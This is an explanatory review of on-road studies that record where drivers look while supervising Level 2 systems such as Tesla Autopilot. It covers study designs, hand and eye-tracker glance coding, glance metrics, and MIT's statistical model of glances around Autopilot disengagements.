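# Where drivers look while supervising Autopilot and similar driver assistance: evidence from on-road glance studies

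## What does a driver do while a Level 2 system steers, and why record where they look?

A Level 2 system, also called partial automation, both steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example, and several other carmakers sell similar systems. With the system on, a driver can travel for miles without turning the wheel or touching a pedal, but must still notice a stopped truck ahead and brake if the car does not. Since about 2016, research groups have put cameras in cars on public roads and recorded where drivers look with these systems on and off, mostly to find out whether drivers keep watching the road when they no longer have to steer.

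### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower car while the driver steers. At Level 2 the car controls both. Steering is the part of driving that forces people to look up. Someone who looks down for several seconds under adaptive cruise control will soon drift out of the lane, but on most stretches of motorway a Level 2 system will keep the car in its lane.

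*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) quotes the 2016 edition of the SAE standard on how the car and driver share the work. The system handles steering and speed, and disengages as soon as the driver asks it to. The driver does the rest of the driving, supervises the system, steps in when safety requires it, and decides whether the system should be on. SAE International (2021) puts this more plainly in a chart for the public: "You must constantly supervise these support features." According to the copy of the chart in the organisation's magazine, *SAE Update* (2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

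At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it but may look elsewhere until then. A Level 2 driver can't rely on such a request. Russell and colleagues point out that the standard defines a "request to intervene" only from Level 3 upwards. They use the phrase for the alerts in their own Level 2 cars, but in four of the five models they tested the alert came on because the car sensed no hands on the wheel, and in the fifth because the car was crossing a lane line. None of these alerts meant that the system had recognised a hazard and was handing it over. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't mean that the road ahead is clear, so a Level 2 driver has to keep watching it.

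SAE International defines a "role" as what the design expects of a person, whatever the person actually does, so the definition can't establish whether drivers watch the road. A driver who stops monitoring the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level also applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so a Tesla with only its cruise control on is operating at Level 1.

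The boundary is less clear in practice than on the chart. The standard excludes lane keeping assistance, which nudges a car back when it nears the line, because it acts only briefly. Yet some of the cars that Russell and colleagues lent out steered only when they approached a lane marking, while others steered to stay in the middle of the lane. Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, a review of behaviour and crash studies, criticise research nominally about Level 2 for sometimes mixing the two kinds of steering. The criticism seems especially fair for glance research, since a driver whose car wanders between the lines has more reason to keep looking up.

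Four systems account for much of the on-road work:

- **Tesla Autopilot** combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* requires hands on the wheel at all times. The car measures the driver's turning force on the wheel, issues stronger and stronger alerts if it finds too little, and locks out a driver who keeps ignoring them for the rest of the trip.
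- **Volvo Pilot Assist** also requires hands on the wheel.
- **GM Super Cruise** lets the driver take both hands off on roads that GM has mapped for it, while a camera checks that the driver is facing the road.
- **Ford BlueCruise** does much the same on Ford's own set of approved roads.

Tesla no longer sells quite the same Autopilot that these studies examined. Electrek (2026) reported in January that the company had dropped Autosteer as standard equipment on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, so buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). That system also handles junctions, roundabouts and turns, according to *About Self-Driving* in Tesla's owner's manual. It remains Level 2, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) noted in August, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving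 makes seniors safer*, confirmed in November that the driver must still monitor the road. Drivers now have to supervise much more of the driving, and glance data from Autopilot on highways may not apply to a car that turns left across traffic.

### Two expectations about spare attention

Drivers find supervising a Level 2 system light work. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, in *Acclimatizing to automation*, put nine people in a Tesla Model S on English motorways and had them rate their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100%. The average was 19%. They cite an earlier Autopilot trial with twelve test drivers that produced the same figure, and another in which drivers who already knew the Tesla rated an empty highway at 10%, compared with 25% for newcomers. The samples are tiny, but all three studies found low workload. Hardly anyone disputes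 that a car that steers itself leaves the driver with attention to spare, but there is disagreement about where that attention goes.

Drivers might pay more attention to the road when a Level 2 system steers. Keeping a car in its lane takes constant small corrections, and a driver freed from them can look further ahead, check the mirrors more often and read the signs. Lennox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with experience of a Level 2 system were more aware of their surroundings when using it. Those whose awareness improved also spent more time looking ahead, to the sides and in the rear-view mirror.

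The opposite expectation is that drivers will turn their spare attention to something more interesting than an empty motorway, such as the phone or centre screen within reach. Supervising a machine that seldom errs is dull, and each uneventful mile makes looking away seem safer. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an analysis of video from drivers using Autopilot on open roads, starts from the concern that partial automation depends on people monitoring the system for long periods, while its apparent reliability encourages them to do so carelessly.

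Both could be true of different drivers, or of one driver in different months, and Mica Endsley reported exactly that in the most quoted early account of driving with Autopilot. Endsley is a human factors researcher known for her work on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). In 2017 she published a study in which she was the only participant, driving a Tesla Model S over six months. According to Heikoop and colleagues' summary, she felt more aware with the automation on, because controlling the car took less of her focus and she could give more of it to traffic and road signs. She rated her workload low, and her ratings fell slightly, from about 1.3 in the first two months to 1.0 in the next two, on a scale from 0 to 5. Her ratings of trust, satisfaction and usefulness rose over the six months.

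She also reported moments of confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected switches between automated and manual control, and lapses of attention. Lennox and colleagues add that her mind began to wander as time went on, and that her attention strayed to texting and to adjusting the navigation and the sound. Biondi et al. (2018) attribute these problems partly to the car's design. They say it gave her so little information about what the system could and could not do that she misunderstood it, and that she monitored it less because it seemed to work.

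One driver proves very little about drivers in general, and this one was a specialist in attention who knew what to look out for in herself. Her expertise may have helped her notice lapses that an ordinary owner would miss, or she may have had fewer of them. Her account does supply a pattern to check in other drivers, in which the same person benefits from the system and has lapses in attention while gradually coming to trust it more.

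Glances are a natural way to check this, partly because a Level 2 system leaves researchers little else to measure. In manual driving, steering and pedal movements provide a continuous record of how closely someone is attending. Most of that record disappears when the system is on, and a driver with a hand on the wheel can still be reading a message. The two expectations also predict different glance patterns. If relief from steering frees attention for the road, drivers should look around more widely, at mirrors and neighbouring lanes, without spending more time on the phone or the centre screen. If it invites them to look elsewhere, glances to the phone and the screen should become more frequent or last longer. Researchers are particularly interested in glances of more than two seconds because these are linked to crashes. The question had some urgency after May 2016, when a Tesla Model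 S under automated control struck a semitrailer near Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (2017) investigated the crash at length in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*.

A glance record would have caught Endsley's texting. It would probably have missed her mind-wandering, which can happen with both eyes on the road.

### Why public roads, and three ways of using them

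Simulator studies are cheaper and safer than road studies, and they can present every participant with the same hazard at the same moment. Most research on workload in automated cars has used simulators, according to Heikoop and colleagues. But drivers in a simulator know they can't be injured, so they have less reason to keep watching. Heikoop and colleagues expected real roads to feel more demanding than simulated ones, yet the twelve Autopilot drivers reported 19% workload, compared with 33% in a simulator study. They suggest that the difference may come from the people recruited, the critical events staged in the simulator, or the extra tasks. Simulator results may therefore reflect the staged scenario as much as the automation.

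The difficulty is greater for glances, because researchers need to know what people choose to do when nobody has set them a task. A researcher can hand a participant a phone and time the glances, but that doesn't show how often the participant would have picked it up unprompted. Russell and colleagues argue against relying on test tracks for this reason, since only everyday driving reveals which other activities drivers take up, how often and for how long. Cameras in the car might make people behave better than usual, but Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which that effect wore off in less than an hour.

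On-road studies come in three kinds, and they differ in how much they leave to the driver.

A *naturalistic driving study* records people on their everyday trips, with no experimenter in the car and no set tasks. Endsley's study of a single driver was one, and so are studies of Tesla owners in their own cars. These owners chose the system and have often used it for months, so their habits have had time to form. However, Tesla buyers are not representative of drivers in general.

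A *field operational test* lends instrumented cars to volunteers for ordinary use over a fixed period. The study by Russell and colleagues for the US road safety regulator is one, although its title calls it naturalistic. The researchers lent ten cars, two of each of five models, to 120 drivers around Washington, D.C., for four weeks each. The volunteers had to drive at least 60 miles per weekday and could earn up to $500, none of which depended on using the automation. Cameras recorded the road ahead, the driver's face, the hands and lap, the footwell, the view behind and the instrument panel. The volunteers drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed automated. Lending cars lets researchers compare systems and balance the group by age and sex, but most of these volunteers were new to the technology. If lapses grow with trust over half a year, as Endsley's seem to have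 done, four weeks may be too short to show much of that growth.

In an *instructed on-road experiment*, the researchers choose the route and tell the driver what to do. Heikoop and colleagues asked each participant to follow a Jaguar along the M40, M42 and M5 for about 32 minutes in each direction, and to try to stay in automated mode throughout. On one of the two drives, participants also had to press a button at every bridge. A professional safety driver sat in the passenger seat, ready to speak up, and an experimenter took notes in the back. Researchers can reasonably measure heart rate and workload this way, but they can't find out whether a driver left alone would start texting.

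Researchers who instruct drivers can decide when the system is on, which they can't do in studies of everyday driving. When drivers choose for themselves, they switch it on where the driving is easy. Drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues used the automation less in heavy traffic, in rain and away from interstate highways, where most people would keep their eyes on the road anyway. Comparing glances with the system on and off therefore partly compares easy driving conditions with hard ones. Researchers usually respond by limiting the comparison to driving in which the system was available but inactive. This excludes city streets, but it doesn't account for drivers' own reasons for leaving the system off.

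## How are glances recorded and measured in cars on the road?

Researchers comparing glances with a Level 2 system on and off use cameras to record where the driver is looking and data from the car's electronics to tell when the car is steering itself. To calculate a figure such as "eyes off the road 10% of the time", they must also decide which seconds to examine, who or what judges the direction of gaze, and which places count as road. Different decisions could produce very different figures from the same drive.

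### Cameras and vehicle data in MIT's fleet

Much of what researchers know about glances under Autopilot comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began in 2015 (MIT, 2025) and is partly funded by carmakers, suppliers and insurers. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a fleet of 29 cars: 23 Tesla Model S and Model X, and two each of the Volvo S90, Range Rover Evoque and Cadillac CT6. An updated version of the paper covers the first 37 months, with 122 drivers, 511,638 miles and 7.1 billion frames of video.

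The study has grown since then. MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) reports hundreds of terabytes of data and more than 25 member organisations, but gives no newer count of drivers or miles. The study has also added Tesla Model 3s to its fleet. Fourteen people new to partial automation each borrowed one for a month, and Mueller, Gershon and colleagues analysed the drivers' behaviour around attention reminders in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024).

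Some participants were owners who let MIT keep cameras in their cars for more than a year. Others borrowed an MIT car for about four weeks to commute in. Borrowers had to commute on particular highways, pass checks of their criminal and driving records, and complete about an hour and a half of training. They probably knew more about the system at the start than most people who buy a car with it.

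The recording equipment is cheap and fairly ordinary. A small computer in the boot collects video from three or four webcams at 30 frames per second. One films the driver's face, one the driver's body and the cabin, and one the road ahead. Some cars have a fourth camera pointing at the instrument panel. The computer also tracks the car's position by satellite and reads messages from the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the car's components.

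Those messages show whether Autopilot is on, but carmakers publish little about what each one means, so Fridman and colleagues save all of them in raw form and decode them later. The fourth camera captures information that never appears on the network. Their software then lines up the videos and matches each frame with the vehicle reading closest in time. In poor light the cameras can slow to 15 frames per second, and the software then repeats frames to fill the gaps.

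After this step an analyst can look up the state of the system at any instant. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), for example, matched vehicle data, position and video from 98 Autopilot trips by two drivers, totaling about 97 hours. But studies can still define "off" differently. Mueller and colleagues count Autopilot as off both when the driver is doing everything and when cruise control is managing the speed. Russell and colleagues, in the field test around Washington, kept those two conditions separate.

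### Choosing epochs and coding them by hand

The MIT collection included 2.2 billion frames of face video, or roughly 20,000 hours, which was too much to label by hand. Fridman and colleagues hoped that neural networks would label it, so that researchers could study whole trips instead of short epochs. However, the main Autopilot glance analyses have used epochs that people coded.

One way to choose epochs is at random. Russell and colleagues picked random moments from each driver's four weeks and took the ten seconds before and five seconds after each one. They aimed for up to twelve epochs per driver in each state of the system. This gave them 1,295 epochs with steering and speed both automated, and 1,052 with the system available but inactive, meaning that the car was travelling faster than 40 mph on a road with visible lane markings.

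The 1,295 epochs total about 5.4 hours of video and represent 70,384 miles of driving. That may be enough for a fair average, since the epochs are random and come from many drivers, but it is not much data on rare behaviour. A kind of glance that happens once an hour would appear about five times. Each driver contributes a similar number of epochs regardless of how much they used the system, so the result describes the average driver better than the average mile.

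Epochs can also be built around events. Mueller and colleagues started theirs ten seconds before an attention reminder and ended them ten seconds after it stopped. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 epochs in which the driver chose to switch Autopilot off. Event-based epochs are good for before-and-after comparisons because the driver, the car and the road stay much the same. They are less useful as a guide to ordinary driving, because a driver about to take over the steering has a reason to look up, and a reminder often comes when the driver has stopped moving the wheel.

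Trained annotators step through video of the driver's face and label each frame with the area the driver is looking at. *Investigating Drivers' Head and Glance Correspondence* (2016), a study of drivers on roads around Blacksburg, Virginia, used 16 labels, including the road ahead, each mirror, the phone, a passenger and closed eyes. One label covered frames in which the annotator couldn't see the driver's eyes but could tell the driver was looking away from the road.

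Frame rates vary between studies. Russell and colleagues used 15 frames per second, so a 15-second epoch needs 225 labels, while the MIT Model 3 videos ran at 30. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, another on-road study, used ten. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, warns that coding at ten frames per second misses many short fixations and so biases the data towards longer glances.

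Coding glances is tedious and partly a matter of judgement, so most teams check the results. *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes two procedures used on MIT's data. For an older set of highway videos, two people coded everything independently and resolved disagreements through mediation, a method that *Owl and Lizard* (2015) treats as accurate enough for training software. For the Autopilot switch-offs, one person coded each video, and the researchers tested how well coders agreed. Mueller and colleagues had a senior annotator review a random 30% of epochs and an MIT lead review another 10%.

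According to the 2021 review, coders typically agree about 90% of the time. If that figure is a plain percentage of frames, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because drivers look at the road for most of a trip. A coder who marked every frame "road" might agree with a careful one on 80 or 90% of them. Disagreements are probably also most common where they do the most harm. The review gives the example of a driver looking down from the road to the speedometer, which takes only a slight eye movement. Random errors of this kind should affect measurements with the system on and off about equally and leave the difference between them intact, but systematic errors may distort it.

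Coding errors have changed at least one published result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, worked with MIT on a study of drivers who borrowed a Volvo S90 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. The researchers later found errors in the coding of the S90 footage, recoded all of it, and found that the drivers were more than three times as likely to show these signs. They also dropped the Range Rover half of the study from the paper, which had no apparent errors but had not gone through the same validation. Inattention rose in both versions of the S90 result, but with only ten drivers, the size of the increase depended heavily on the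 labels.

Software could make the labelling more consistent, though it has trouble with the same videos. Banerjee and colleagues trained a neural network to sort face images into six areas, and list changing light, glasses and camera position among the obstacles. A camera on the steering column and one by the mirror give quite different views of a driver looking at the road, and a network trained on one view can do much worse on another. Some drivers turn their heads to look around, while others move little more than their eyes, which is harder to see on video.

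### Eye trackers built into the car

An eye tracker measures the direction of gaze directly, so researchers don't have to code glances by hand. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, used eye trackers that Volvo and the supplier Autoliv had installed in ten Volvo V60s in western Sweden. These cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, a combination just short of Level 2.

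The tracker recorded a driver's gaze as "on-path" if it fell inside an ellipse 20 degrees wide and 14 degrees high, "off-path" if it fell outside, and "unknown" if the tracker lost track of the driver's eyes. Fifty metres ahead of the car, the ellipse is nearly 18 metres wide, or about five motorway lanes.

The raw signal flickers, and a flicker can cut one long glance into several short ones. Morando and colleagues cleaned it in six steps:

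1. They discarded glances that the start or end of a driving segment had cut off.
2. They discarded neighbouring on-path and off-path glances if a loss of tracking hid the change from one to the other.
3. They filled in losses of less than 0.3 seconds when the driver was looking at the same area before and after.
4. They absorbed glances of less than 0.15 seconds, which are too short for a real fixation.
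5. They added losses of less than 0.1 seconds during a change of direction to the glance that followed.
6. They removed off-path glances of less than 0.3 seconds as probable blinks.

The last step follows an international standard, ISO 15007, which also gives the usual definition of a glance. A glance begins as the eyes move towards an area, includes every fixation there, and ends when they leave for another area. Removing very short glances raises the average glance length, so averages from an eye tracker and from hand coding may differ slightly for the same driver.

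Morando and colleagues checked the tracker against face video in 45 segments of 20 seconds each. They also found that its glance lengths in manual driving were close to those from two large American studies that coded glances by hand. Their final data set covered about 163 hours, roughly 30 times the 5.4 hours of automated driving that Russell and colleagues coded.

This signal covers more driving but gives less detail about what the driver saw. It doesn't distinguish a glance at the side mirror from a glance at a phone, because both are off-path. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, note that eye trackers in general can objectively measure only the direction of gaze. Researchers have to work out why the driver looked there.

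### What counts as looking away

Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, distinguish coding glances by direction, by target and by purpose. Coding by direction, as in the Volvos, records only which way the eyes point. It is easy to automate, but researchers define the "road centre" differently. Halin and colleagues found that some studies use a circle and others a rectangle, with widths from 8 to 20 degrees. Some researchers fix this area on the windscreen, while others centre it on where each driver looks most often.

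Coding by target records the object the driver looks at, such as a mirror, a phone or a cyclist. This is closer to what people mean by distraction, because the researcher can separate objects that matter for driving from those that don't. Coding by purpose records whether the driver has collected the information that the situation demands. A driver who stares straight ahead while changing lanes would score perfectly if glances were coded by direction, but would fail if they were coded by purpose, because the driver never checked the mirror. Coding by purpose is the most sensible of the three methods in principle, but it requires the researcher to know the road layout, the traffic rules and where the driver has already looked, which is difficult for thousands of video clips.

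Most on-road studies record which area inside or outside the car the driver is looking at, then group these areas into "road" and "off-road", though not all studies group them the same way.

| Where the driver looks | Russell and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues | Morando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and side windows | Road | Road | Off-path |
| Instrument panel | Off-road | The car has none | Off-path |
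| Centre screen | Off-road | A category of its own | Off-path |
| Over the shoulder | Off-road | Off-road | Off-path |

All three schemes count an over-the-shoulder check of the blind spot as looking away, even though it is good driving. Mueller and colleagues explain that some over-the-shoulder glances occurred while drivers were talking to people in the back or reaching for something on the rear seat. The instrument panel is even harder to classify, because a Level 2 driver has to look there to find out whether the system is on. If drivers check the panel more often when the car is steering, a study that counts those glances as off-road will record supervision as inattention.

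The problem is worse in Tesla's Model 3, which has no panel behind the wheel, only a large screen in the middle of the dashboard. The screen shows the car's speed, the state of Autopilot and the attention reminders, along with maps, music and menus. The face camera therefore can't distinguish a driver checking whether Autosteer is active from one choosing a song. Hand movements don't always show which the driver is doing either, because the scroll wheels on the steering wheel adjust Autopilot's speed and also control the screen.

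Mueller and colleagues gave the display its own glance category and classed looking at it or touching it as a driving-related activity. This was reasonable because they could not separate driving-related uses of the display from other uses, but it means that some menu browsing counts as driving-related. Reading or watching the display made up 82% of everything in that class. Counting all glances at the display as off-road would create the opposite error, because Model 3 drivers would be recorded as looking away whenever they checked their speed. This was less of a problem for most of the Teslas in the earlier MIT research, because the Model S and Model X had a separate panel behind the wheel.

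### Turning glances into numbers

Suppose a driver makes *n* off-road glances in *T* seconds, lasting *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ seconds. Almost every figure in this literature is calculated from these quantities.

The table shows three 60-second cases. In case A the driver looks away five times, for 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.4 seconds. In case B the driver looks away twice, for 3 seconds each time. Case C is the same driving as case A, but the 2.4-second glance was to the instrument panel, which the researchers count as road.

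| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off-road share | 100 × (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) / *T* | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Mean off-road glance length | (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n* | 1.2 s | 3.0 s | 0.9 s |
| Glances per minute | 60 × *n* / *T* | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of long glances | 100 × (number with *d* > 2 s) / *n* | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Longest glance | largest *d* | 2.4 s | 3.0 s | 1.2 s |
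| Longest total in a cluster | largest sum of *d* within one cluster | 3.6 s | 6.0 s | 1.2 s |

Cases A and B have the same eyes-off-road share, although most people would consider A safer. The share is the number of glances multiplied by their average length and divided by the total time, so a study that reports only the share can't show whether drivers look away more often or for longer. Behaviour is the same in A and C, but in C, classifying glances at the instrument panel differently removes two-fifths of the off-road time and the only long glance.

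The share of long glances also has a weakness, because it depends on the number of short ones. If the driver in case A added five half-second glances, the share of long glances would fall from 20% to 10%, which looks like an improvement, even though the eyes-off-road share would rise from 10% to about 14%. Counting long glances per minute or per hour avoids this problem.

The longest glance is the easiest measure to understand, but it tends to increase with the amount of driving recorded. A driver observed for ten hours with the system on and one hour with it off will probably make their longest glance with it on, even if the system has no effect on where they look. Comparisons are fair only over similar amounts of driving. Short epochs also limit the longest glance that can be recorded, since a 15-second epoch can't capture the full length of a 20-second glance.

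A cluster is a run of off-road glances separated only by brief looks at the road. There is no obvious limit for "brief", so researchers have to choose one. The table uses one second, and I assume that the 1.2- and 2.4-second glances in case A are half a second apart, as are the two glances in case B. A cluster's total glance time excludes the looks at the road. Gaspar and Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, include the largest such total among their measures. Morando and colleagues instead studied the on-path glances between off-path ones. They measured the share that lasted a second or less, because such a short look may not be enough to judge how fast the car is closing on something.

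Even the number of glances depends on the coding. If a driver looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds and then at the centre screen for another 1.5 without looking up, a coder with separate labels for the two can count two ordinary glances. An eye tracker that only distinguishes on-path from off-path will record one long glance of 3 seconds. The share of time with eyes off the road is the same either way, which may make it more trustworthy for comparing studies, despite the detail it hides.

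### Glances that nobody could code

All of these measures require video that shows the driver's eyes. Night driving degrades the video, and dark sunglasses hide the eyes in daylight. Mueller and colleagues were missing glance data for 1,229 of the 3,786 epochs (about a third) in which the car gave only the mildest attention reminder. Hands were easier to see, and data on them were missing for 704 epochs. More controlled studies can lose much less data. In the on-road study of take-over requests, the researchers set aside four of 120 test-drive segments because they couldn't see the driver's eyes for long enough.

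Glance data were missing more often for the more serious events. Of the 72 epochs in which the reminders escalated, 42 lacked glance data. Usable data exist for five of the 16 occasions on which Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues analysed only complete epochs, and report that adding the incomplete ones did not change the patterns much. That is somewhat reassuring, but we can't learn much from partial records about epochs in which the eyes were never visible. Drivers might look away more at night, when there is less to see and they are more tired, or they might look away less because the dark makes them wary. These data would mostly not show either difference.

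## What do the MIT studies of Tesla owners show about glances with Autopilot on?

Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab published three linked papers in 2020 and 2021 on Autopilot use and where Tesla owners look. The owners drove their own Model S or Model X on highways, mostly around Boston, while MIT's cameras recorded them for a year or more. With Autopilot on, they looked less at the road and more at the centre screen or down towards their laps. The published figures only partly show how much of this change came from longer glances and how much from more glances.

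### Before and after the driver switches off

Drivers switch Autopilot off far more often than it switches itself off. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, a reprinted news story, the car initiated only 0.5% of the nearly 20,000 disengagements in MIT's data. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied 298 highway disengagements in which the driver chose to take over and nothing urgent was happening.

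MIT researchers compared drivers' glances just before Autopilot was switched off with their glances in the manual driving that immediately followed. Drivers looked away from the road 36% of the time with Autopilot on and 24% of the time after it was switched off. Because the two periods were back to back, the comparison is largely unaffected by people's tendency to use Autopilot where driving is easy.

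The MIT group's off-road category includes mirrors and side windows, so part of the 24% for manual driving reflects good driving. The percentages therefore aren't comparable with those of Mueller and colleagues. The seconds after Autopilot is switched off probably also contain more mirror checks than usual, because people often take over to change lanes or leave the highway, and both require a look around. Those extra checks would raise the 24% and make the measured gap between Autopilot and manual driving smaller than the gap in idle looking.

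In about a third of the events, drivers had their hands off the wheel before they took over, which Tesla's instructions forbid. Smith (2021), in *Tesla drivers are ‘inattentive’ when using Autopilot*, quotes a Tesla spokesperson who said that drivers at highway speed typically get a warning every 30 seconds or less if the car detects no hands on the wheel. A driver could therefore keep both hands off the wheel for up to about 30 seconds without a warning.

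### Does the change build up during a drive?

People watching for rare events tend to get worse at it as the minutes pass, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The 2020 paper's Autopilot glances come from the last seconds before a switch-off, when drivers may have been most bored. If so, drivers who had just switched the system on would still be watching the road closely, and the sensible remedy would be to limit how long people use it at a stretch.

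The group tested this in a 2021 conference paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, which followed 16 owners from switching Autopilot on, through steady use, to switching it off. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer, and took their hands off the wheel more often. Business Insider's *Tesla drivers looked at the road less when using Autopilot* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that behaviour "changes immediately after engaging Autopilot" and stays changed until the driver approaches the switch-off, which counts against a slow build-up. Business Insider took the quotation from the group's later journal paper, but the periods that paper analyses begin only 20 seconds before a switch-off, so the conclusion presumably rests on the conference analysis.

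So drivers' glances seem to change abruptly rather than gradually, at least within one drive. Mueller and colleagues studied whether drivers new to the system behave the same way.

An immediate change in glances doesn't prove that Autopilot caused it. Drivers may switch the system on because they already want to find a song or answer a message. The order may not matter much for the safety of the people in the car, since either way the driver is looking down while the car steers, but it matters for predicting what would happen without the system. Some of those drivers would have waited for a red light, and others would have picked up the phone anyway.

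Drivers sometimes look up to prepare in the seconds just before a switch-off, so they may look away more during steady Autopilot driving than the 36% suggests. This affects how to interpret the other two papers.

### A model that produces glances

The longest of the three analyses is *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, published in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2021. It covers 290 times that drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on highways, including the 20 seconds before each switch-off and the ten seconds of manual driving after it. The total is about 97 minutes of driving with Autopilot on and 48 minutes with it off.

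The researchers wanted to use this video to model sequences of glances, because an average such as 36% leaves out their order, which determines whether a driver is looking up when the car in front brakes. A model that produces realistic sequences, second by second, can represent a driver in a computer simulation of traffic. The researchers hoped it would allow "new safety benefit analysis through simulation", as quoted by ScienceAlert, and so help policymakers and the designers of driver support systems.

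The model has two main parts, both Bayesian generalised linear mixed models. One describes where the driver looks next, and the other describes how long the driver looks there. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model works.

When a driver is about to look away from the road, the model assigns a probability to each place the driver might look next. These probabilities depend on whether Autopilot is on.

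| Next glance after the road | Autopilot on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and side windows | 25% | 50% |
| Down or centre stack | 50% | 20% |
| Instrument panel | 15% | 20% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 10% |

"Centre stack" means the middle of the dashboard, where a Tesla has its touchscreen, and "down" covers the lap, where people hold their phones. The statistical model doesn't store these percentages directly. It works with the logarithm of the odds of one place against another:

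log(*p*(down or centre) / *p*(mirrors)) = *a* + *b* × *A* + *u*

Here *A* is 1 when Autopilot is on and 0 when it is off, and *u* is a correction for the individual driver. In manual driving the odds in the table are 20 to 50, or 0.4, so *a* is the logarithm of 0.4. With Autopilot on the odds are 50 to 25, or 2, which is five times as high, so *b* is the logarithm of 5, about 1.6. *b* measures Autopilot's effect on this choice, separately from how long drivers look.

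**How long it lasts.** Glance lengths can't be negative, and they are lopsided: most are short and a few are very long. Statisticians often handle such data by modelling the logarithm of the length *d*:

log(*d*) = *c* + *e* × *A* + *v* + random variation

Each area has its own *c* and *e*. If a typical look at the centre stack lasts one second in manual driving, *c* is 0. If *e* is 0.2, a typical look lasts about 1.2 seconds with Autopilot on. Because of random variation, two looks by the same driver at the same screen can still last 0.6 and 2.5 seconds.

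The corrections *u* and *v* make the model "mixed". They account for differences between drivers, since one owner may check the mirrors constantly while another hardly does. Without them, a driver with many epochs would dominate the averages. The model estimates a correction for each driver but assumes that drivers resemble one another to some extent. A driver with only three epochs therefore gets an estimate close to the group's average, because three epochs are weak evidence that a person is unusual. With forty epochs, the estimate mostly reflects the driver's own pattern.

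A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of values that *b* could plausibly take and uses the coded glances to narrow it. The result might be a 95% probability that *b* lies between 1.2 and 2.0, meaning that Autopilot multiplies the odds of looking down, compared with looking at a mirror, by between 3.3 and 7.4. Most people want to read a statistical interval this way, and in a Bayesian analysis that reading is correct. But the interval is reliable only if the model and the data are sound. It doesn't account for the possibility that a coder mislabelled glances at the screen or that the owners were unlike other drivers.

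### One simulated half-minute

Each simulated sequence starts 20 seconds before the switch-off, with the driver looking at the road. The computer draws a length for that glance, then picks at random where the driver looks next. With Autopilot on, there is a 25% chance of a glance at the mirrors or side windows and a 50% chance of a glance down or at the centre stack. In manual driving, those chances are 50% and 20%. In this simple version, the driver looks back at the road after each glance elsewhere.

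| Starts at | Where the eyes go | Length | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20.0 s | Road | 6.0 s | |
| −14.0 s | Down or centre stack | 2.3 s | 0.62 |
| −11.7 s | Road | 4.2 s | |
| −7.5 s | Mirror | 0.7 s | 0.11 |
| −6.8 s | Road | 3.3 s | |
| −3.5 s | Down or centre stack | 1.1 s | 0.48 |
| −2.4 s | Road, through the switch-off | 4.4 s | |
| 2.0 s | Mirror | 0.8 s | 0.48 |
| 2.8 s | Road | 3.9 s | |
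| 6.7 s | Down or centre stack | 0.9 s | 0.63 |
| 7.6 s | Road, to the end of the epoch | 2.4 s | |

The imaginary driver looks down when the number 0.48 comes up before Autopilot is switched off, but looks at a mirror when the same number comes up afterward. The only thing that has changed about the driver is that Autopilot is off.

This driver looks away for 4.1 of the 20 seconds on Autopilot and 1.7 of the 10 seconds afterwards, or 21% and 17%. One run means very little, because another would come out differently. To check a model like this, researchers generate many complete sets of epochs, each with different plausible values for *b*, *e* and the rest, and compare the simulated glances with the real ones. If the real drivers looked at the road in 70% of epochs at a given second, most of the simulated sets should come close to 70% at that second. Most should also come close to the real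 spread of glance lengths and the real differences between drivers.

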